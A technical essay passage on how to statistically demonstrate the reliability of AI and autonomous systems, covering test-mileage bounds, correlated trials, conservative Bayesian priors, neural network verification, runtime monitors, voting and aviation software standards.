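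In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human driving in the US led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, its cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data from about 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach that number after 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

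Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same failure-free test for injuries takes only about four million miles. That is why Waymo's record can show a clear reduction in injuries but not yet in deaths.

These calculations favor the tester by assuming that trials are independent, that the test contains the same mix of demands as real use, that the system stays the same and that someone notices every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

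### Many runs of few scenarios

Suppose a tester runs 150 scenarios 20 times each, for 3,000 runs. Runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 3,000 different scenarios would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}$$

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. ρ equals the share of total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 for system A from the first section, which could fail on any task, and 1 for system B, which always failed on the same tasks.

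With 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The 3,000 runs are therefore equivalent to about 450 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate of about one in 150 instead of one in 1,000. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview had a correlation of about 0.5. At that level, the 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

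Correlation between runs can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The safe course is to count scenarios and ignore the repeats. If a scenario has failure probability x, the chance that all 20 runs succeed is (1 − x)^20, which is never more than 1 − x. So 150 scenarios with no failures are at least as strong evidence as 150 successful independent trials, however the failure probability varies between scenarios. That is enough to support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate.

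Failures can also cluster in time, as the self-driving disengagements did. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models this with two unknowns: the chance that an execution fails, and the chance that it fails when the previous one did. If a failure is followed by another 90% of the time, failures come in bursts of ten on average. Bursts then start about a tenth as often as independent failures would occur at the same overall rate, so a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs, not 3,000, to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs.

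### Rare regimes

Suppose instead that the tester draws 3,000 demands at random from real use and sees no failures. The overall failure rate is then at most about 0.1%. But a regime that makes up 1% of demands will have supplied only about 30 of the 3,000, so its failure rate could still be nearly 10%. To get 3,000 trials from that regime by random sampling, the tester would need about 300,000 demands.

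Stratified testing avoids most of these trials. The tester divides the demands into regimes and draws a chosen number from each, for example 3,000 night drives and 3,000 day drives. The claim about each regime has its own 5% chance of error, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in both together should set each at 97.5%. This takes about 3,700 trials per regime, which is still far fewer than 300,000.

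The tester can then put a limit on the overall failure rate by adding up the limits for each regime, weighted by its share of demands. If only the total matters, a rare regime needs little testing. A regime that makes up 1% of demands and fails at most 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to support that 1% limit. This would be a poor rule for a medical scanner, because patients with a rare disease would face the full 1% risk.

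The number of regimes grows quickly with the number of conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives an example in which rain, wind and time of day, with two values each, define eight regimes. Ten such conditions would define 1,024, and testing each one 3,000 times would take more than three million trials.

The method keeps a separate record for each situation, including a measure of uncertainty about it. In a typical setting, this measure is 2/(N + 2) after N observations, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 18. A component can collect the observations in shadow mode, running on a real vehicle without controlling it. If the car estimates a 70% probability that it is raining, the method credits 0.7 of an observation to rain and 0.3 to dry weather.

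Herd and colleagues tried the method on software that detects people and vehicles in road images. It revealed situations where the software performed poorly, and others with hardly any data, that a single overall failure rate would have hidden. But the method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. For example, a hospital that divided its X-rays by age and sex would have missed the effect of the chest drains, however many X-rays it tested.

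### Finding out the real mix

A stratified test also needs the true share of each regime, because an overall score holds only for the mix tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on one tester's mix and 86% on another's, but would score 90.7% with the real proportions of cats and dogs in Germany.

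For automatic trains, Wiesbrock proposes a probability model of the whole operational design domain, including the weather, the track, the signals and the people near the line. There are too many combinations to list the probability of each, so engineers state how often each feature occurs and describe the main dependencies, such as summer being warmer than winter, and an algorithm calculates the rest. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need. The test cases are only as representative as the model, so anything the engineers leave out of it will also be missing from the tests.

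Companies can check such a model against logs of real use. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 events for a precision of 20% applies here too, so a company would need about 96,000 logged demands to estimate the share of a regime that makes up 0.1% of demands. This takes less work than testing, because someone has to identify which regime each demand belongs to but doesn't have to decide whether the system handled it correctly.

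The 3/p bound also applies to logs. A kind of demand that never appeared in 100,000 logged demands could still make up 3 in 100,000 demands, and the system might fail on all of them. A tester who draws every test case from that log can't support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, however many tests the system passes.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the operational profile to assess language models. Its method divides tasks into domains such as law and coding, and coding into languages such as Python and C++. Good results in Python raise the estimate for C++ somewhat but don't affect the estimate for law. The method weights each domain by how much it is used, then calculates the probability that the model will succeed at all of a given number of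 future tasks. Because it starts from a range of prior opinions instead of one, it gives a range for that probability.

They note that earlier statistical work on language models, including a method by Miller at Anthropic that allows for related test questions, did not model the profile explicitly. Their own method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which they say does not hold for agents, because memory and earlier tool use affect later tasks. An agent that misfiles a document on Monday may fail on Thursday because of it, and no one has a comparable method for counting such failures as independent trials.

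### Testing faster than real life

Butler and Finelli acknowledged that accelerated testing can work for a system that rarely has to act. If the system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate drops from 1.14 million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Testing a system with rare inputs can still be slow, because each input tends to take longer to process and someone has to decide whether each answer was right.

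That last requirement is often the main difficulty for AI. A company could run three million simulated customer conversations in parallel much sooner than it could serve three million customers. If the program that marks them misses one failure in five at random, a test that finds no failures supports a modestly higher limit on the failure rate, 3.75/n instead of 3/n. But if the program misses every failure of one kind, such as polite answers that misstate the refund policy, the test sets no limit on that kind.

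Simulators can also concentrate on dangerous situations. In importance sampling, a tester makes hazards more common than they are in reality and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

F_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of the situation x_i in real use, and Q is its probability in the simulator. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car on one trip in 100,000, but in half of the simulated trips. Each failure in that situation gets a weight of 1/50,000. If the car hits the child in 10 of 1,000 simulated trips, the estimated collision rate is one in five million trips. Random testing would need about five million trips to produce one such collision.

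*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the simulated disturbances depend on the current state of the system, which helps steer a run towards failure. This can make far fewer runs necessary, but the tester has to know P, the real-world probability of each disturbance. The simulation also has to be realistic, so a simulated child, for example, must look and move like a real one to the car's sensors. If a disturbance is ten times more frequent than the tester assumed, the rate of failures it causes is also ten times higher than estimated.

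Scenario-based testing has a similar problem. Testers put a car through a list of difficult situations, such as a cyclist swerving or a lorry braking suddenly, because these are rare in ordinary driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this is more efficient than driving miles, but calls for better statistical grounds for judging when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulation. A car that passes 1,000 difficult scenarios is probably safer than one that fails 50 of them, but to estimate crashes per million miles, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs and how much of the danger on real roads the list covers.

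Independent testers have even less information. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that car companies disclose little about their own test protocols and that the driving software is hard to interpret. An outsider therefore can't use the design to predict where the car will fail.

### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, if a car has a separate and fairly simple emergency-stop system, they have some reason for confidence before its first mile. Bayesian inference expresses such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The assessor updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior, and uses it to calculate the probability that the reliability claim is true. When a test has no failures, however,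 that probability depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p, a looser limit than ε.

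They prove that this worst prior puts all of its probability on two failure rates. After a test with no failures, the first is ε itself, with probability θ, because that is the worst rate that still meets the goal. The second lies just above p, with probability 1 − θ, because a system that barely misses the claim is the hardest kind of bad system to expose. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

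$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives, for small failure rates,

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\epsilon}$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply this to the RAND example, where p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They suppose the company is aiming for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The table gives their results for 10% and 90% prior confidence, plus two more rows from the same formula.

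| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With even prior odds that the claim is true, the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's 275 million. Prior odds of 9 to 1 reduce it by three-quarters, to 69 million miles, but driving those miles only raises the odds to 19 to 1, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. By the same calculation, someone who is already 95% sure that the goal has been met needs no road test, but that would hardly persuade a sceptical regulator.

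The argument then depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how many earlier systems with similar designs and verification turned out to be as safe as intended. They expect the best evidence to come from safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and are simple enough to verify. An agent built around a large language model has no comparable record, so it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that such an agent is 100 times safer than a person at the same job.

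With only this partial belief, no amount of testing can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal. Failures also greatly increase the amount of testing the method requires. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible.

The prior that produces the most cautious answer to one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can produce an optimistic answer to another, such as what failure rate to expect on average. An assessor who reuses it for the second question may wrongly believe the result is conservative.

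### Problems with a single failure rate

The RAND calculation and the conservative Bayesian one both treat a car as a black box with one unknown failure rate. Peter Popov, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, argues against this approach in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2026). He favours a multivariate model with separate unknown failure rates for different parts of the operational design domain.

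Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles in cities and 5 million on freeways without a fatal crash. A calculation that assumes a single crash rate for all roads gives an upper limit of 3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The freeway miles alone support an upper limit no lower than 60 per 100 million. A customer who drives mainly on freeways and relies on the overall figure could therefore be trusting a limit 20 times lower than the freeway evidence supports. In his talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Popov also distinguishes the average safety of a fleet from the safety of a particular car, which may be driven on very different roads.

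Popov's approach seems right for any system with clear regimes, but it doesn't add any evidence to the five million freeway miles. To reach a stronger conclusion, an assessor would have to assume that city driving reveals something about freeway driving, and justify that assumption.

A record can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by allowing a dangerous movement. In the paper's example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind, but a cruder log would show only that there were four failures.

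Salako and Muhammad show that cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. Treating every failure as the worse kind doesn't solve the problem, because their result concerns the total failure probability as well as the choice of which mistake to worry about.

Interpreting even a detailed log requires judgement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented one. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad add that successive decisions affect one another, so treating them as independent is an approximation at best. Thousands of decisions on one quiet road provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

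### Starting again after an update

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change during the test. Suppose a company has 1,000 units running day and night and replaces their software every six weeks. Each version runs for 1,000 × 24 × 42 hours, or about one million. If nothing fails, that supports a limit of about three failures per million hours. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours before the next update, the company would need about three million units. Frequent updates can therefore prevent a company from ever collecting enough evidence about any one version, even as the fleet's total operating hours grow.

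Discarding the earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update changes little. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend their method to this case by adding a second belief, held with confidence φ, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the human-level claim with 90% prior confidence. The new version must then drive the following distance without a death to support the same claim.

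| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% rather than 100% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, this adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, despite the earlier record. This happens because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which is a weaker belief.

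More evidence about the old version can eventually increase the number of test miles the new version needs. Tens of millions of clean miles make the old version look better, which at first reduces that number. But the worst-case prior includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. An extremely long clean record makes that possibility more credible, and the number of further miles starts to rise. The same mathematics applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city, where φ becomes the company's confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for the car.

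Salako and Muhammad describe another approach, by Bishop and colleagues, in which a company begins with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free experience accumulates. The company predicts the chance of getting through a limited period without a failure, rather than proving a tiny failure rate at the outset. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of no prior opinion, a fleet with one million failure-free miles would have about a 9% chance of a failure in the next 100,000 miles. Starting small limits how many people face the risk while it is still poorly known, although the first users still face it.

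The hardest number to justify is φ. An update that causes negative flips, such as Waymo's school-bus fault, may still be no worse overall, so they don't rule out a high φ. But to base φ on its past releases, a company would need to know how many of them raised the rate of fatal failures, and measuring those rates would take the hundreds of millions of miles it had hoped to avoid. It would need some other reason for confidence, such as knowing that the update can't affect the emergency brake.

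## Mathematical proofs and protective system designs

Testing alone can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, so such a claim needs other evidence. A developer can try to prove mathematically that a neural network never gives certain wrong answers, or build the system so that a wrong answer does little harm.

### The collision-avoidance proofs

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody would think to test. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype's 45 small neural networks used the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder to produce either a "clear of conflict" message or an instruction to turn.

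The team proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. "Far enough" and "close" are defined as ranges of numbers, so engineers can write each property as a set of inequalities.

To prove a property, the software searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range that produces a forbidden output. If it can show that there is none, the property holds. Each of the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network calculates a weighted sum and then applies a rule called ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. For any one combination of on (positive) and off nodes, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. The search is hard because 300 nodes have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

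Verification software can sometimes prove a property of a neural network without checking every on-off combination of its nodes. Suppose a network has one input x and two nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is the first minus the second. We want to prove that the output is at least 1 whenever x is between 1 and 2. Two nodes have four on-off combinations, but in this range the first node is always on and the second is always off. The output is therefore x, which is at least 1, so the property holds. If the range were −1 to 1, either node could be on or off, and the software would have to consider separate cases.

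Reluplex starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations as it goes. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a node only when the repairs don't work. Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many nodes. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

For what they cover, these proofs are stronger evidence than any test record. But they cover only the network's calculation, so they don't show that the sensors supply correct numbers or that the recommended turn will avoid the intruder. A proof also applies to only one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the developer has to run the proof software again after an update, though that is far easier than repeating millions of miles of driving.

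### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

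The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks. One of the largest networks is an image classifier named after VGG-16, a design whose standard version has about 138 million weights. That is far more than ACAS Xu has, but far fewer than the many billions in large language models. Tools don't necessarily solve every problem they attempt, and the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. A typical problem about an image classifier concerns tiny changes to a single picture, which leave most nodes fixed on or off, as in the range from 1 to 2 above. A proof about all possible pictures would be much harder.

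In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judged that methods for guaranteeing robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems, and not to a self-driving car's object detector.

Computer rounding, which makes repeated runs of a language model diverge, also complicates proofs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a case very close to the boundary can still be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. A proof for use in an aircraft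 would therefore have to allow for rounding on the aircraft's own computer.

### Two definitions of robustness

The usual property for an image classifier is local robustness. Let f(x) be the network's answer for image x, and let γ be the largest change allowed. The network is locally robust at x if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\gamma$$

This says that no change of that size, however carefully someone chooses it, alters the answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts this worst-case standard with probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a random change leaves the answer the same:

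$$PR(x,\gamma)=\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\big],\quad x' \text{ drawn at random with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\gamma$$

If one input change in a million alters the answer, the network isn't locally robust, but its probabilistic robustness is 0.999999. An attacker could search for that one change, so local robustness matters for security. Zhao argues that probabilistic robustness is more practical where nobody is attacking the system, because safety usually requires low enough risk rather than none.

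Probabilistic robustness is also easier to test than accuracy. By the 3/p rule, if 30,000 random changes to an input all leave the network's answer the same, that supports an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that such a change alters the answer. A computer can run these tests quickly, and nobody has to label the changed inputs, because the test only compares the network's answers with each other. But the result depends on which random changes the tester chooses, and these may not resemble real disturbances such as dirt on a lens.

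Both definitions apply to one image at a time, and neither requires the network's original answer to be right. A network that misreads an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and keeps doing so no matter what noise is added, counts as robust at that image.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Ideally, a carmaker would prove that its system outputs "pedestrian" for every image containing a pedestrian. To do this, someone would have to define those images in terms of pixel values, including images of people in wheelchairs, people in costume and people half hidden by a van. Nobody knows how to write that definition. If engineers could write it, they could use it as the detector and wouldn't need a neural network.

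ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are already quantities such as speed and course. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that proofs about neural networks often resemble static analysis more than proofs that software is correct. Static analysis checks conventional software for particular kinds of fault.

The same problem is more severe for language models. "Give a true and helpful answer" has no definition in terms of tokens. Even robustness is hard to define, since changing "can" to "can't" is a small edit that should change the answer, while a complete rewording may not need to change it.

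Developers can sometimes prove things about a model's output instead of the model. If a model writes a program and someone has a formal description of what the program must do, verification software can check the program against that description, however the model produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach in which a model translates an informal requirement into formal language, a tool reports any errors, and the model tries again. This can remove contradictions, but a formal statement can pass every check and still differ from what the person meant.

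### Relying on the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical computer systems, argue that safety claims should rest as little as possible on the AI. Engineers can justify a target of one failure in a billion hours for aircraft software because they understand its design in detail. That understanding gives them confidence before testing, and a feasible amount of testing can add to it. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to have the same confidence. Safety claims should therefore rest on simpler parts that engineers do understand, which check the AI's behaviour and step in when necessary.

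The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Inside that block, AI can fly the aircraft in any way. A conventional navigation system acts as the runtime monitor, and if the aircraft is about to leave the block, a conventional guidance system takes over as the backup. The safety claim depends on these two systems rather than on the AI, and engineers can certify them by established methods.

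The contribution of the monitor is easy to express. Let r be the rate at which the AI does something dangerous, and m the share of those actions that the monitor and backup fail to stop. Monitors also raise false alarms, and an unnecessary intervention can itself cause harm. If false alarms occur at rate a and each has probability h of causing an accident, then

$$\text{accident rate}=r\,m+a\,h$$

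If an AI does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the protection fails on one in 10,000 of those occasions, these failures cause one accident every ten million hours. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of the resulting emergency stops causes a crash, false alarms cause one accident every million hours. That is ten times as many, so making the monitor more sensitive could make the system more dangerous.

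The value of m must also be estimated from cases where the AI is wrong. A monitor that catches 99.99% of hazards overall might do much worse on the ones that confuse the AI, especially if the two share information. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that used the same software's list of objects would have had the same bad information.

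A monitor with its own simple sensors avoids that dependence, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a conventional emergency brake that stops for anything ahead. It would do little about a car coming from the side, and it might stop hard for an empty cardboard box. They suggest putting another AI-based safety system between the main system and the brake. This intermediate system might change lanes early to avoid the box, so the brake would rarely have to act. Nuclear plants use a similar sequence: a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects deviations, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee.

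### Restricting the conditions and handing over cases

A system needs less monitoring if it never enters the conditions it handles badly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that doesn't need to recognise cyclists because it has its own track. They also propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts, each with a suitable backup. For example, the backup could use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras and speed control on a highway.

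A detector then has to recognise which conditions apply, and its mistakes count too. System B from the first section always fails on a tenth of its tasks. If the detector diverts 95% of those tasks, and mistakenly diverts 2% of the others, B's failure rate on the tasks it still handles drops from 10% to about 0.6%. All the remaining failures are tasks that the detector missed.

A system can also abstain, which means declining a case when its confidence is low. Suppose it would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and it declines the 200 in which it is least confident. If those 200 include 60 of the errors, the error rate on the rest falls from 10% to 5%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 200 will include only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate will stay at about 10%. For many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, confidence was nearly unrelated to whether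 the agent was right.

A system that abstains also needs somewhere safe to send the case. A hospital can pass a scan to a radiologist, but a car can't stop making decisions in the middle of a junction. The person who takes over can also be wrong, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so a developer shouldn't assume that human review catches every error.

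### Voting

Running a system several times and taking the majority answer can remove random errors. If system A is right 90% of the time on every task and three attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.729+0.243=0.972$$

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The vote reduces the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. It doesn't reduce system B's failure rate, because when system B fails a task once, it fails it all three times.

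Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time on some task, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, a majority vote of three answers is right only 35% of the time. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% on tasks the model usually gets right and zero on tasks like this one. Voting therefore makes the system more consistent, but not always more accurate.

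In practice, voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, so it works for a diagnosis code but less well for a letter to a patient. The attempts must have no effect until the vote is over, so an agent can't vote on a refund by issuing it three times.

### Failing together

When a system fails a task on every run, using several different systems may not solve the problem, because they can all fail on the same task. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. They had 27 people at two universities each write a version from the same specification, and ran each one on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

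AI models have additional reasons to fail together. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed at the same time, so multiplying their individual failure rates gave the wrong failure rate for the group. Using different models helps only if they have different weaknesses. The eight chest X-ray models that Li and colleagues tested had different pre-training, yet they all relied on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung. Because chest tubes are a treatment for the condition, all eight models could miss it in a patient who has not yet been treated.

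When failures are rare, a small overlap between two systems' failures can greatly increase how often both fail together. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If just 1% of the first system's failures come from situations that also defeat the second, both fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often.

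Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different systems is generally more reliable than using one, but they object that nobody can show how much more reliable in a particular case. Confirming a joint failure rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure, the kind of testing the second system was supposed to make unnecessary. They would therefore use different systems to reduce how often the certified backup has to act, and base the safety claim on that backup.

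### A requirement for an aircraft's sign detector

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement on a neural network from a safety target for an aircraft. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, used the example of an emergency braking system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. He considered only the system's alert to the pilots, not its automatic braking. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is an extra layer of protection, and the effects of its failure count as minor.

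The network examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches a sign. Additional software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of the images. The requirements follow from one another.

| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Alert to the pilots | Malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Sign detection, per flight | Fails at most 4 times in 10,000 |
| Sign detection, per taxi operation | Fails at most 2 times in 10,000 |
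| Network, per image | Misses the sign at most once in 10 |

The halving from 4 to 2 in 10,000 allows for the two signs that an aircraft meets on an average flight. To get the last row, let q be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. The system fails to confirm the sign if there are at least seven misses, so if the images are independent, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}q^i(1-q)^{12-i}$$

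At q = 0.124 this is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai chose the stricter limit of 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. Even a network that misses a tenth of all images would be good enough here.

The calculation is valid only if the images are independent, and successive images of one sign clearly are not. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and the network misses about 9% of images on the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10%, which meets the requirement in the last row, but the system fails on at least 1% of approaches, 50 times the limit.

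Pai acknowledges the correlation. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, which he says the developer must then verify with realistic, correlated data. The most important test is therefore of whole approaches rather than single images. About 15,000 approaches without a failure would support the limit of 2 in 10,000. Testing on this scale is feasible because the failure is minor.

The same issue affects how much the alert adds to safety. Suppose pilots overlook one sign in 10,000, and the alert misses 2 in 10,000 of the signs they overlook. Both then miss one sign in 50 million. But if half of the pilots' mistakes happen in low sun that also blinds the camera, both miss about one in 20,000. Pai also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

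### Tasks with no simple check

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this approach is limited by what a simple monitor can check. A monitor for an airspace boundary needs only the aircraft's position, but a monitor for medical advice would have to determine whether the advice is right. A simple program that could do that could replace the model. For open-ended tasks, the monitor therefore usually has to be another AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a monitor only weakly assured, and associate weak assurance with failure rates of around one in 1,000.

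Even an accurate monitor may lack the context it needs to judge a request. When someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, the text alone may not show whether the person is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. Many developers put protections inside the model, but these rely on the same interpretation of the request, so a misunderstanding can cause both the model and its protection to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend checks outside the model, designed for each application.

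Waymo's record is a reasonable argument against requiring certified monitors for every use. Its cars depend heavily on machine learning to perceive the road, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Requiring a simple monitor that can handle every hazard could have kept them off the road. But Waymo could collect this crash data only by deploying the cars, so developers who need to make a strong safety claim before deployment still need another argument.

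Open-ended tasks often contain parts that a simple program can check. When an AI agent handles refunds, for example, a program can confirm that the order exists, block a second payment and cap the amount at $50, even though it can't decide whether the customer deserves the refund. If the agent handles a million requests a year and wrongly pays out on one in 1,000, the company loses at most $50,000 a year to those errors. Given that error rate, the company can establish this limit without proving anything about the language model. A chatbot that advises people whether to go to hospital has no equivalent cap on the harm from a wrong answer.

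## What safety regulators and standards ask for

A spending cap may be enough when a company can decide for itself how much risk to accept on refunds, but a company that sells aircraft, cars, medical devices or reactor equipment must also satisfy a regulator. The requirements vary widely between industries. Some regulators set a maximum failure rate, while others accept an argument that the remaining risk is low enough, or lower than the alternative. Many of the rules are written for software whose engineers can explain what every line is for.

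### Aircraft software

Manufacturers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the European industry publishes as ED-12C. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that has no effect on safety. The FAA's target of one failure in a billion flight hours applies to a failure condition of the airplane, and DO-178C doesn't set a corresponding failure rate for the software. It requires developers to follow a stricter process for more critical software, with 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

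Much of that process depends on traceability. Suppose an airplane must warn its crew if it sinks below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this into detailed requirements, and a programmer writes a line of code that compares the altitude with 500. A reviewer can trace the original requirement to that line and back. The developer also measures how much of the code the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

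A neural network passes these checks too easily. The code that runs it is short, since it mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and a single test image exercises nearly all of it. But whether the network detects a runway depends on millions of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. DO-178C can therefore show that the computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network's answers are right.

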